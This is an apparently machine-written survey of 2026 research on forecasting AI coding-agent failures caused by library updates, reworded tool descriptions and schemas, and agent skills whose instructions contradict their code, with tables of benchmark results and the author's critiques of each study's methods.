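When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from one visible test and let them try again, success rates rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in most cases. GPT-4.1-mini improved from 44% to 68% on the hidden tests and from 50% to 79% on the visible tests, so the gap widened from 6 to 11 points. Some of its new answers evidently passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

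### When documentation contradicts memory

A developer can also put the new documentation in the prompt. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 11 models and 270 real changes to Python libraries. All the changes were in versions released after December 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. The models were fairly old and mostly small, including CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o mini.

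For each change, the models wrote a short program after receiving either a brief description of the update or that description plus the full documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program followed the update at least in part, and its judgements agreed with human ones 91.4% of the time. The researchers then ran the programs that passed this check, using the new version of the library.

With the description alone, models wrote programs that followed the update in an average of 74.64% of cases, and 42.55% of those programs ran. Documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all programs that both followed the update and ran rose from about 34% to 58%.

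Ashik and colleagues sorted the changes into three kinds before testing. The averages over the 11 models are:

| Kind of change | Followed, description only | Followed, with documentation | Ran, description only | Ran, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced function (45) | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% |
| Modified function (128) | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% |
| New function (97) | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% |

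When models had full documentation, they did worst on both measures with modified functions. The researchers suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what the model remembers. But when models had only the description, they ignored replacements most often, and programs with new functions ran least often. The kind of change is therefore a poor predictor unless the forecaster also knows what information the agent will have.

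The difference between modified and new functions in the last column also depends on one model, CodeLlama-13B. Only 14% of its programs for modified functions ran. Without it, the averages are about 63% for both kinds of function.

Memory of the old interface explains only some of the failures. Even after the researchers prompted the model to reason and check the code, 195 programs ignored the update. In 42.1% of these the model left the change out, and in 16.4% it used only the old interface. Leaving out a new optional argument may do no harm if the program doesn't need it, and a program that runs may still be incorrect.

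### Changes that raise no error

A change to a function can make a program fail without raising an error. In Python 3.9, using "sum" to add ten prices of 0.1 gives 0.9999999999999999 because of rounding. Python 3.12 adds more accurately and gives 1.0. A program that compares new totals with ones it stored before the upgrade may find a mismatch, even though the function's name and parameters are the same.

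A static comparison of the two interfaces would show no difference, and LibEvoBench's method would label this function stable. A test would also miss the change if it used only inputs for which both versions return the same result. For example, both return 3.75 when adding 1.5 and 2.25.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong repairs pass such tests. Its 73 tasks involve programs that must keep meeting the same requirement after an update to Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) or the database SQLite. In the main experiments, each repair was a choice from a fixed set of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and check it against hidden tests.

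When the visible test used only typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one input based on the release note, the developers' description of the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the test still rejected 1% of correct repairs. The researchers learned from the release note where the versions would differ, which often can't be learned by comparing function names and parameters.

Wrong repairs were harder to catch when the library change was silent than when it raised an error. With typical inputs, 57% of wrong repairs passed for silent changes and 30% for changes that raised an error. The extra input reduced these rates to 8% and 5%. Chen and colleagues labeled the changes as silent or error-raising before the runs but decided to compare the two groups afterwards, so this result is weaker than their preregistered ones. These rates also don't measure how often agents make wrong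 repairs.

The 41% depends on which wrong repairs are available, so it is not a general rate either. A larger set of code fragments reduced it to 28%, because most of the added wrong choices failed visibly. The repairs that language models actually choose are more informative. With typical inputs, the test accepted wrong repairs in 98 of 456 attempts by Qwen3-8B and 71 of 456 by gpt-oss-20b. With the extra input, the counts fell to 24 and 8.

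In a later experiment, models also wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input, adding the extra input reduced the share that passed from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain. One extra input can also miss errors elsewhere, such as a repair that uses a slightly too high limit.

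### Tasks chosen because they fail

None of these results shows how often an ordinary library update causes a failure, and neither do those from VersionExec. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) introduced VersionExec to test code under different library versions. Each of its 316 tasks has one environment with older libraries and one with newer libraries. Given only the task description, the model Kimi-K2.5 solved 32% of the tasks in the older environments and 41% in the newer ones.

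The low rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. They looked for functions that change or disappear in older versions, had GPT-5.4 solve each task, and dropped the tasks where its solution passed in both environments. If they had started with 1,000 tasks and dropped 900, GPT-5.4 would have failed in at least one environment on all 100 that remained, even though the version could have caused failures in at most 10% of the original tasks. The true share could be lower, because tasks that are too hard for GPT-5.4 regardless of version also stay in the set.

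*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VersiBCB, a benchmark built by taking working code and changing the library versions until it failed. The benchmark therefore shows how models handle breaks, but not how common breaks are. To estimate how common they are, researchers would have to run perturbation tests on a random sample of library updates, including harmless ones.

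VersionExec is still useful for comparing different kinds of help on the same tasks. Its tasks were chosen for their sensitivity to versions, but stating the library name and version helped only a little. Kimi-K2.5's success rate rose by 3.8 points in the older environments and 3.0 in the newer ones, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 2.0 points in the older ones and fell by 0.7 in the newer ones. When Le-Anh and colleagues instead supplied relevant source code from the installed libraries, Kimi-K2.5's success rate rose to 38% in the older environments and 46% in the newer ones.

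### From labels to a forecast

Agent failures caused by library changes are probably among the best candidates for prediction, because much of the necessary information is public before an agent runs. So far, though, the evidence only meets the "advance label" grade.

Labels from the version histories usually identified the functions that models would get wrong more often, and release order showed where the gap in error rates would be larger. Cipollone and colleagues found the same pattern in three other libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp) but did not predict its size.

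Chen and colleagues could make a held-out forecast by relating failure rates to code counts in PyTorch and NumPy, then predicting the rates for SciPy. The forecast would need to beat the rule that models make more mistakes with newer changes. The numerical prediction they did make was about their test. They expected at most 10% of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs to pass with the extra input, but 11.4% did.

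Predicting agent failures also requires knowing whether the change raises an error. The second attempts in GitChameleon 2.0 suggest that an agent that runs its code can often use an error message to correct it. A change that is rare in the training text and raises no error should therefore be especially risky, but nobody has tested the two features together.

A model may easily handle even a library change that it cannot have seen in training. Chen and colleagues removed the release notes from four tasks about a version of SQLite that came out after the models' likely training cutoff. Four models made 9 correct repairs in 16 attempts, compared with about 4 expected from random choice. The requirement, the code template and the example inputs often gave enough information to work out the repair. Four tasks are weak evidence, but a forecast based only on training dates would not account for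 this information.

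## Rewritten tool descriptions and renamed parameters

A library or server update often changes both what a function does and how its developers describe it. Researchers isolate the effect of the text on an agent by keeping the function fixed and editing only what the model reads, such as a tool's description, its parameter names or the list of available tools. MCPEvol-Bench mixed rewordings with other edits, so it could not separate the effect of the wording from the effects of those edits.

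### Choosing between equal tools

Researchers can test the effect of wording by offering a model two tools with the same function, editing one description, and counting how often the model picks each tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tried edits such as assertive wording, a claim that the tool is actively maintained, and usage examples. They found that such edits can strongly shift a model's choices without changing what the tool does. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BiasBusters*, built a benchmark of interchangeable tools to measure such preferences. Tool names and the order in which tools are listed can also affect a model's choice.

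If either tool can complete the task, an agent can change which one it prefers without failing. The change does harm when the favoured service is slow or unreliable, a risk that *BiasBusters* also raises. Suppose an agent books meetings through two calendar services and uses each half the time. Service A works in 95% of attempts and service B in 80%, so the agent succeeds 87.5% of the time. B's developers then write a more assertive description, and the agent picks B in 90% of cases. Its success rate falls to 81.5%. The drop of 6 points is the 40-point shift in choices times the 0.15 difference in reliability.

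Anyone can measure the reliability of the two services without running the agent, and the difference in reliability limits the agent's loss to 15 points, however the new description is worded. The actual loss depends on how the agent reacts to the wording. If both services were equally reliable, even a complete switch would cause no loss.

### Outdated examples, new names and extra tools

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) directly measured failures under "interface drift", which they define as changes to a tool's text that leave its function alone. They tested three changes: adding outdated examples that use old parameter names, renaming the parameters, and adding distractors, which are extra tools with similar descriptions that the task does not need. Outdated examples create a contradiction in the text the model reads,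 because the example and the schema use different names for the same parameter.

Each task asks for one tool call, which a program compares with the correct call. They took 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the necessary details are scattered through a conversation between several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which mostly consists of single requests. On the DICE tasks, they also tested each change separately with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

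| Change | Score before | Score after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Parameters only | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| One distractor | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

The first two drops are about four and two tasks out of 300. The score before any change also varied by a point between the four runs, so rerun variation could explain most of both drops. Renaming probably did little harm because the model read the current names just before making its call, unlike a model that calls library functions from memory.

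The distractor did more damage, but every DICE task originally came with exactly one tool, so adding a second introduced a choice of tool where there had been none. Going from 26 tools to 27 may matter much less. The finding that description edits were harmless on DICE also doesn't contradict the results on competing tools, because an edit can't lead an agent to choose a different tool when only one is available.

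On the BFCL tasks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues made more changes at once and added three distractors. They ran the same test on several models:

| Model | Tasks solved before but not after (of 200) | Score after the changes | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 58.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38 | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 11 | 63.5% | 66.5% |

The larger Qwen model lost more than three times as many tasks as Llama, although the two ended with the same score. Llama started with fewer solved tasks (at most 138, compared with at most 165 for Qwen), but that difference is too small to explain the gap in losses. GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%. As with the edited servers, the amount of damage depended on the model, even though the kind of change was known in advance.

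The researchers invented the changes themselves, then compared them with 11 entries from the Notion and Stripe changelogs. Six entries matched the edits to descriptions or parameters, three resembled the added tools, and two were larger redesigns. The changes are therefore realistic, but 11 entries are too few to show how common each one is.

### Catching a bad call

The last column of the table comes from a repair layer called SchemaShield-Lite, which works without retraining the model. In the calendar case, the agent sends "date" instead of the new name, "start". A validator compares the call with the schema and finds that the required field "start" is missing. It puts this error, the faulty call and a short restatement of the tool into a new prompt, and the model calls the same tool again. If the original call did not name a tool, the model must first choose one from the list.

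With Qwen3.5-9B, repair raised the score from 71.7% to 81.3% on the DICE tasks and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the BFCL tasks. It recovered 19 of the 22 DICE tasks and 33 of the 45 BFCL tasks that the model had solved before the changes but not after, and it caused no new failures. The other gains, 10 DICE tasks and 12 BFCL tasks, were on tasks the model had failed before the changes.

A second attempt alone does not explain the improvement. In separate runs, repeating the same prompt brought the scores only to 72.7% and 61.0%. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tools brought them to 75.3% and 62.5%. The detailed error report therefore seems to matter, much as error messages helped models correct outdated library code. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allowed a longer answer for the repair call than for the first call, so some of the gain may come from fewer calls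 being cut off.

The validator detected most of the new failures because the model had left something out. Of the tasks lost to the changes, 20 of 22 on DICE and all 45 on BFCL involved an invalid or incomplete call. The other two DICE failures passed the validator but contained wrong values, and a third still had a wrong hashtag after repair. These results cast some doubt on the researchers' explanation that distractors confuse the model about which tool to use, since a call to a distractor with properly filled fields would have passed the check. The extra tool apparently led to unfinished or unnamed calls more often than to the wrong choice of tool.

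A validator cannot catch a wrong call that fits the schema. If a user asks for a meeting on Tuesday and the agent enters Wednesday under "start", the call passes. Of Qwen3.5-9B's wrong calls after the changes, including those on tasks it had never solved, 22 of 85 on DICE and 11 of 84 on BFCL passed. Validation also misses the cases Kim and Kang studied, in which a server changes the meaning of a valid call.

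*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) found the same limit in a small pilot that gave a model identical information about its tools either as prose or as a formal schema. The schema reduced malformed calls but not valid calls that were unhelpful. The model had only half a billion parameters and solved no task in any version, so the pilot cannot show how either format affects success rates.

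The validator detects a bad call only after the model has written it. Before any run, a developer can compare the old and new schemas and reliably predict that the server will reject every call that uses "date". This comparison does not predict how often a particular model will write "date", and the three models in the table show how much that rate can differ. Detection may be enough for a developer who only wants to prevent damage, since a rejected call does little harm if the agent can try again, but it does not help a developer decide which updates to test first.

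### Agents trained on a fixed set of tools

Training might explain why models react so differently. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model, so they knew exactly which tools it had seen. They built 12 tools that look up places in Beijing, distances and ticket prices, and replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones to keep the model from answering from memory. They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks, one by having it imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and the other by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers in the right format (reinforcement learning).

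Both versions of the agent, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement, did almost perfectly on new tasks with the original tools. When Lv and colleagues kept a familiar tool name but rewrote the description to forbid its use, the imitation-trained agent's accuracy fell by 50.4 percentage points. It fell by 45.3 points when a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of its replacement, and by 28.0 points when they reversed the order in which two tools depended on each other and documented the new order. The agent trained by reinforcement coped better with the misleading name and switched readily to the replacement tool, but it also did much worse when the order was reversed.

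The main results are grouped by kind of change, with no measure of distance from the training tools, so they don't directly test whether distance predicts these losses. The pattern does count against the simplest measure, the amount of new text. Moving the agents to medical registration changed the requests, the tools and their output at once, yet Lv and colleagues report a significant loss there only for the imitation-trained agent. Reversing one dependency changed far less text but hurt both agents, and it broke the sequence of steps they had practised. A useful measure would probably have to include whether a practised sequence still works, which someone could check before a run from the training tasks and the new documentation.

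The amount of training is not a simple predictor either. Lv and colleagues write that robustness declined with training, but in the forbidden-tool test, the imitation-trained agent's performance drop was largest after 200 training steps (67.7 points) and shrank to 50.4 points after 800.

Their attempt to fix the problem is more informative. They added three kinds of altered examples to the imitation training, separately and together:

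| Added to the training data | Forbidden tool | Replaced tool | Reversed order | Refusals when unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies from tools | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

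The first three result columns show the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the original tools. The last column shows how often the agent correctly refused a task after a tool it needed had permanently failed.

Each addition mostly fixed the failure it resembled. Practice with unexpected replies nearly eliminated the loss from replaced tools but barely affected refusals, while practice with unsolvable tasks did the opposite. Whether the training data contained a given kind of change is a relational feature, and here it predicts the losses better than training time does. The prediction is imperfect, since rewording names and descriptions also helped with the reversed order.

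The prediction is also not fully independent of the failures, because Lv and colleagues designed the additions after diagnosing those failures. Their examples of unexpected replies include a tool that redirects the agent to another tool, which is one of the test conditions. Outsiders also rarely know what commercial models' training data contained.

### Missing fields in the documentation

Developers can inspect documentation even when they know nothing about a model's training. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, examined 24,955 tools from 14 datasets and found 17 kinds of information in their documentation. Every dataset gave a tool's name and function, but only two gave advice on when to use a tool or stated the conditions for calling it. A missing field is easy to detect without running anything, so it would be a convenient predictor if its effect were stable.

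The study measured the effects by adding or removing one field at a time in a set of office tools. A single field changed the success rate by an average of 6.34 percentage points, up or down. With GPT-4o, removing the label for a tool's subject area lowered success in all three reported kinds of work, by 3.75 to 13.75 points. Adding the conditions for calling a tool always raised success, by 0.75 to 11.25 points. Marking which parameters are required raised success by 2.50 points in data analysis but lowered it by 5.61 points in email tasks.

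The direction of a field's effect also depended on the model. When Lu and colleagues repeated the data analysis tasks with GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the direction differed between models for 12 of the 17 fields. Removing the marks for optional parameters worsened the performance of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Haiku's success rate by 7.5 points.

The three models agreed on whether a field helped or hurt for five of the 17 fields, which is little better than chance. If a coin toss decided the direction for each model, they would agree on a quarter of the fields, or about four. GPT-4o's results agreed across the three kinds of work on six fields. Either the fields affect agents differently, or many of the effects are so small that variation between runs decided their direction. Lu and colleagues describe repeated runs for their later evaluation but not for this experiment, so the two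 explanations are hard to separate. In either case, knowing which fields are missing does little to help predict how a new agent will perform.

The DocsChisel system revises tool documentation for each agent based on that agent's failures, without trying to predict them. It runs the agent, has a language model diagnose the failed runs, rewrites the documentation and runs the agent again, which takes about 13 minutes per tool. On 829 requests not used for the rewriting, this nearly doubled the success rate on average. The result shows that better documentation can prevent many failures.

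### Overlap between descriptions

The other obvious property to measure is how much the descriptions overlap. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues, 2026) studies a workplace chat agent at Microsoft that sends each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email, calendar or people search. If two descriptions are too similar, the model may send a question about someone's manager to the general people search. Zhou and colleagues call this a skill collision.

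Zhou and colleagues measured routing with F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of requests sent to a skill that belonged there, and the share of requests belonging to a skill that reached it. With descriptions that employees had tuned by hand, the agent scored 79.4 out of 100 on 372 test requests. The researchers then replaced one description at a time. The agent averaged 78.4 with descriptions that a language model wrote from the skill's name alone, and 79.2 after a single rewrite based on routing errors. Scores typically varied by about 0.8 points per skill between repeated runs. The differences are small partly because eight of the nine descriptions stayed the same in every test.

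Overlap is used here to explain failures after they occur, not to predict them. Zhou and colleagues found the collisions by looking at misrouted requests and did not test whether a similarity score for each pair of descriptions would have predicted them. Nine skills make only 36 pairs, so it would be easy to rank the pairs by similarity and check whether the agent confuses the most similar ones most often. Chattopadhyay and colleagues could run a similar test by comparing distractors that have similar descriptions with distractors that do not. Without that comparison, the damage on the DICE tasks could come from overlap or from the presence of a second tool.

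Zhou and colleagues propose a warning sign, but checking for it requires a run. Two of the nine skills started with low scores on the training requests (58.1 and 66.7) and gained about 30 points each. The researchers concluded that these gains did not carry over to the test because the skills' purposes overlap with those of other skills, which rewording cannot fix. Yet in their results, the agent with the rewritten descriptions beat the hand-tuned version by 1.6 points for one skill and 0.3 for the other. Both margins are small, but they are poor evidence that rewriting failed.

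They then checked whether a low starting score also predicted failure on ToolBench, a public collection of about 16,000 tools, and found the opposite. Tools that started below 65 gained an average of 6.3 points on new requests, compared with 0.6 for the others, probably in part because they had more room to improve. This is one of the few cases where a rule found in one setting was tested in another.

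The effect of rewriting tool descriptions also depended on how the agent received its tools. ToolBench's original descriptions are short placeholders. When the model chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, replacing them with fuller descriptions written by a language model lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points. When a search step first picked 20 candidates from the whole collection, the same kind of replacement raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Someone who knew only the old and new descriptions could not predict whether F1 would rise or fall.

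The search step makes one kind of failure predictable without running the agent. The search scores every description against the user's request and passes the 20 best matches to the model. If a rewrite pushes the needed tool out of the top 20, no model can choose it. A developer with a set of typical requests and the correct tool for each could run the search on the old and new descriptions and count how often the correct tool drops out of the top 20. If no other tool could do the job, that count would be the minimum number of new failures on requests the agent used to handle. Zhou and colleagues used the search results to supply the model's candidates, decide which descriptions to rewrite, and give the rewriting model examples of tools that the search had wrongly picked.

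## Agent instructions that contradict the code they come with

An agent skill can contradict itself because it packages instructions with the code they describe. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) describes a skill as a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, with a short description and a set of instructions, and may also contain scripts, reference documents and other files. The agent usually sees only the description at first, and opens the rest if the skill seems to suit the task.

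Instructions and code come to contradict each other when someone updates one and forgets the other. Suppose a maintainer changes a script to write dates with the day first, but the instructions in SKILL.md still say the month comes first. An agent that relies on SKILL.md will read 3 May as 5 March.

Developers edit a skill's instructions and code at different rates. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, studied 5,628 frequently edited skills and found that 86% of the changes were to descriptions, instructions and reference text, and only 14% were to scripts and other files. This is partly because only about half of the skills in their larger collection have such files, and many edits to the wording don't affect what the code should do. A skill can also go out of date without being edited if the software it describes changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that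 this may leave no error log.

### Contradictions that an inspector can find

*Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly addressing whether defects found by inspection cause failures when an agent runs. One of its examples is d3-visualization, a skill for drawing charts with the JavaScript library D3. The skill's documentation gives the library's version as 6 in one place and 7.9.0 in another. It also requires sorted data, but the bubble-chart script never sorts it, so the same rows in a different order may produce a different chart. For layouts that a simulation arranges step by step, the documentation requires fixed starting positions and a fixed number of steps, but the code enforces neither.

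An agent using the skill may still succeed if the user supplies rows that are already in order or the agent adds its own sorting step.

Fan and colleagues built SkillAudit, a tool that analyzes a skill without running it, to find such contradictions. It uses four conventional programs to check, for example, whether the code matches its documented interface, and five language-model checkers to look for conflicts in meaning. Two researchers reviewed the reports, and a third settled disagreements. The audit covered 488 skills from GitHub and 87 from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents.

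They confirmed 1,182 contradictions in 385 of the 575 skills, or 67%. Manual review removes false alarms but does not add defects that the tool missed, so the true number may be higher. On GitHub, 86% of the skills with scripts or other resources had at least one contradiction, compared with 59% of those with only documentation.

### Repairing one defect at a time

Fan and colleagues then chose defects from the GitHub skills and built 49 tasks, each around one defect. They wrote each request so that the most direct solution would use the faulty part, and made the input large enough that working around the skill would take more effort than using it. The score is the share of automated checks that the result passes.

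They also made a repaired copy of each skill, changing as little as possible. If the documentation and the code disagreed, they usually changed the code to match. If the code could not do what the documentation described, they narrowed the documentation.

Three models attempted every task three times with no skill, three times with the original skill and three times with the repaired skill. The main comparison pairs each run that used the original skill with one that used the repaired skill, which gives 441 pairs (49 tasks × 3 models × 3 repeats).

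| Model | Original skill | Repaired skill | Gain from repair | Tasks better / worse / same | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.136 | 30 / 9 / 10 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.707 | 0.792 | 0.085 | 26 / 14 / 9 | 0.498 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.023 | 13 / 6 / 30 | 0.689 |

Even a defective skill raised each model's score by about 0.2 compared with having no skill. Repairing the skill added less than that, and only Haiku's gain is clearly more than chance on a simple count of tasks. If repairs had no effect, a split at least as uneven as Haiku's 30 to 9 would occur about once in 1,000 experiments, compared with about 8 times in 100 for Qwen's split and 17 times in 100 for DeepSeek's. This test ignores the size of each change, so it may miss a real effect.

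The defects don't seem to have made the tasks harder by the same amount for every model, although a uniform rise in difficulty can produce unequal drops in score. With the repaired skill, Haiku and DeepSeek were almost level, at 0.877 and 0.893. With the defect present, Haiku scored 0.741 and DeepSeek 0.870. In log-odds, the defects lowered Haiku's score by about 0.91, Qwen's by 0.46 and DeepSeek's by 0.22. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over tasks, but the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek is large.

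### What the models did with the defect

Fan and colleagues went through the logs to see where the models diverged. The agents read the original skill in 97.1% of the 441 pairs, with little difference between models. Their responses afterwards differed much more:

| Model | Read the skill | Followed the defect into failure | Recovered | Failed with both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 30% | 27% | 27% |
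| Qwen3.6-35B | 93% | 24% | 22% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 12% | 56% | 14% |

An agent "recovered" if it triggered the faulty behaviour but its result still passed the checks related to the defect. In the remaining pairs, the agent avoided the faulty part, never read the skill, or used the faulty part with no effect on the result.

On average, agents spent 12.3 steps, or 28% of the run, on the wrong path before correcting themselves. *SkillSpec* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which audited a separate set of skills, warns that capable agents can hide a skill's defects by recovering from them, so a successful result does not show that the skill is sound.

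Fan and colleagues treat following the defect into failure as the mechanism behind the gains from repair, because models rank in the same order by how often they follow defects and by how much they gain from repair. This agreement is partly a result of how they define "followed". They count a pair only if a related check failed with the original skill and passed with the repaired one, and passing that check raises the score. Some pairs could also fit the definition just because results vary between runs. Counting the pairs that passed with the defect and failed after repair would give an idea of how many.

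The logs, unlike the scores alone, separate how often agents followed a defect into failure from how much they lost when they did. The average loss was similar for all three models, between 0.35 and 0.39. The models differed mainly in how often it happened. Haiku did it 44 times and DeepSeek 18, a ratio of 2.4, not the 4.9 that Fan and colleagues state. A forecast might therefore estimate the loss from the task, by counting how many requirements depend on the faulty part, but the chance of following the defect would have to be estimated from information about the agent.

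General ability only roughly predicts how often a model follows defects in a skill. DeepSeek scored highest without a skill and followed defects least often, but Haiku followed them more often than Qwen despite scoring slightly higher without a skill. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and none was among the strongest available in 2026.

Repair did not always help. In 103 pairs, the agent failed a related check with both versions. Repair reduced the number of failed checks in 38 of these pairs and increased it in 28, where the average loss was 0.38. The losses were concentrated in a few tasks, including one on PDF forms, so they were probably not due to chance alone. Removing a contradiction also changes the agent's environment, and this can lead the agent to take a worse approach.

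### Does the number of defects matter?

Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of defects in a skill is a poor proxy for risk. Their experiment cannot test this because every task targets one defect and every repair removes one. The skills may contain other defects, but the researchers did not vary the number of defects or relate it to the scores.

The experiment shows that the same defect can harm one model much more than another, so the number of defects in a skill cannot give the exact loss for every agent. The number could still be useful on average. If each defect independently has a 10% chance of affecting a given task, a skill with one defect is affected in 10% of tasks and a skill with ten defects in about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone choosing which skills to check first would do well to start with the second, even though most of its defects are irrelevant to any one task.

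How often agents meet a defect in ordinary use is also unknown. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the high reading rate is partly a product of their design, because they built the tasks to lead agents to the defect. This is a sensible way to measure the harm a defect does when a task involves it. *SkillSeam* (2026) tests collections of skills on the same principle, since a defect can only appear on a task where the conditions for failure can occur. But an agent asked for a simple bar chart may never open the faulty bubble-chart script in d3-visualization, and an agent that reads SKILL.md has not necessarily reached the faulty part.

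The count also depends on which skills are audited and how a defect is defined. Zhang and colleagues confirmed 763 defects in 239 of 515 skills (46%), compared with 67% in Fan and colleagues' audit of a different set of skills. Zhang and colleagues require that a defect can cause wrong behaviour in a situation the skill is meant to handle. Fan and colleagues mostly leave out code that does more than its documentation describes, because they consider it harmless. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is this kind of code, a function for joining audio files that also deletes the originals, even if the joining fails.

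A test at the chip maker NVIDIA comes closer to Fan and colleagues' conclusion, because its inspection scores do vary. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) scored skills with about 50 fixed rules, subtracting points for each violation, and measured how much each skill improved an agent's results. Across 62 skills, the rank correlation between score and improvement was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.23. A language model's rating of the documentation predicted improvement no better. The result rules out a strong relationship, but many of the violations were omissions, such as a missing author's name, that don't obviously affect whether the code works. A count of real contradictions between instructions and code might predict improvement better.

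### Types of defect

The type of defect may predict failure even though the number of defects does not. Fan and colleagues assigned each defect a type during the audit, before running the agents. The most harmful type was the over-promise, where the documentation describes a feature or guarantee that the code lacks. It accounts for 41 of the 97 pairs in which agents failed because they followed a defect.

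That share means little without the number of tasks of each type. The published rates for over-promises, 50% for Haiku and 22% for DeepSeek, are consistent with a total of 12 tasks, or 108 pairs. If that is right, agents followed the faulty instructions and failed in 38% of pairs with over-promises and 17% of pairs with other defects. The difference is large enough to be useful, but it rests on 12 tasks that the researchers selected, and nobody has tested it on new skills. Haiku's rate for over-promises was also more than twice DeepSeek's, so predicting failure also requires knowing which agent is used.

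Agents recovered most often from semantic conflicts, where the documentation and the code specify different behaviour, doing so in 13 of 18 pairs. Each task produces nine pairs, so these results come from only two tasks and could easily reflect other features of those tasks.

A possible explanation is that an over-promise gives the agent fewer signs that something is wrong. A script that skips the sorting step its instructions promise still runs and returns a plausible chart, much like a library function whose behaviour changes without raising an error. Researchers could test this by labelling in advance whether each defect raises an error.

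Some defects are more directly linked to a particular failure. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examines skills whose short description is missing or unusable, which makes them harder for an agent to find. In a search test, sound skills ranked first for 88.5% of queries, compared with 82.6% for skills with this defect. One could predict from how the search works that the defective skills would rank lower, but not by how much.

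The effect of an outdated detail may also depend on how the skill uses it. An old version number in a comment is harmless, but the same number in an installation command can stop the skill from working. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, describes SkillGuard, a monitor that checks only the details a skill depends on. Checks that ignored this distinction had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases, and its best version found 76% of the known breaks. This is good evidence that inspection can identify an outdated skill, but the researchers did not use SkillGuard to forecast how often agents would fail.

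Contradictions are only one way a skill can cause harm. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, collected 125 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed with one skill but succeeded on the same task with no skill or a similar one. In 86 of them, the skill led the agent to implement a requirement wrongly or leave it out, while only 13 involved a mismatch with the software environment. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found that agents copied a skill's templates even when this went against the task's explicit instructions. An audit of the skill alone would miss cases where the skill has no contradictions but is wrong for the task.

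### A regression that could settle the question

To test whether number, type or reach predicts harm, researchers would need skills with different numbers of defects and tasks drawn from ordinary requests. For each agent, they could fit

loss = b × N + c × R + d × P.

The loss is the agent's score with every known defect repaired minus its score with the original skill. N is the number of defects in the skill. R is the number of those defects that are in the files and instructions the most direct solution to the task would use, and P is the number of defects counted in R that are over-promises. Researchers can count all three before running the agent.

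Suppose b is 0.01, c is 0.10 and d is 0.15. A skill with ten defects, none relevant to the task, would have a predicted loss of 0.10. A skill whose only defect is an over-promise on the direct route would have a predicted loss of 0.26 (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.15). Ranking the two skills by number of defects would then put them in the wrong order.

Skills with many defects may also be harder to use for other reasons. Skills with scripts or other resources are usually more complex than documentation-only skills, and on GitHub they averaged 4.1 contradictions, compared with 1.2. Researchers could control for this by repairing a random selection of the defects in each skill, which changes the number of defects but leaves most of the skill unchanged. A skill with four defects has 16 possible versions, from none repaired to all four repaired.

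The decisive test is to predict losses for new, held-out skills, once with the full formula and once with only N, the number of defects. If N alone did barely better than predicting the same average loss for every skill, it would be a poor proxy for risk. If adding R and P made the predictions much better, inspection would still be useful, provided the inspector knew the task.

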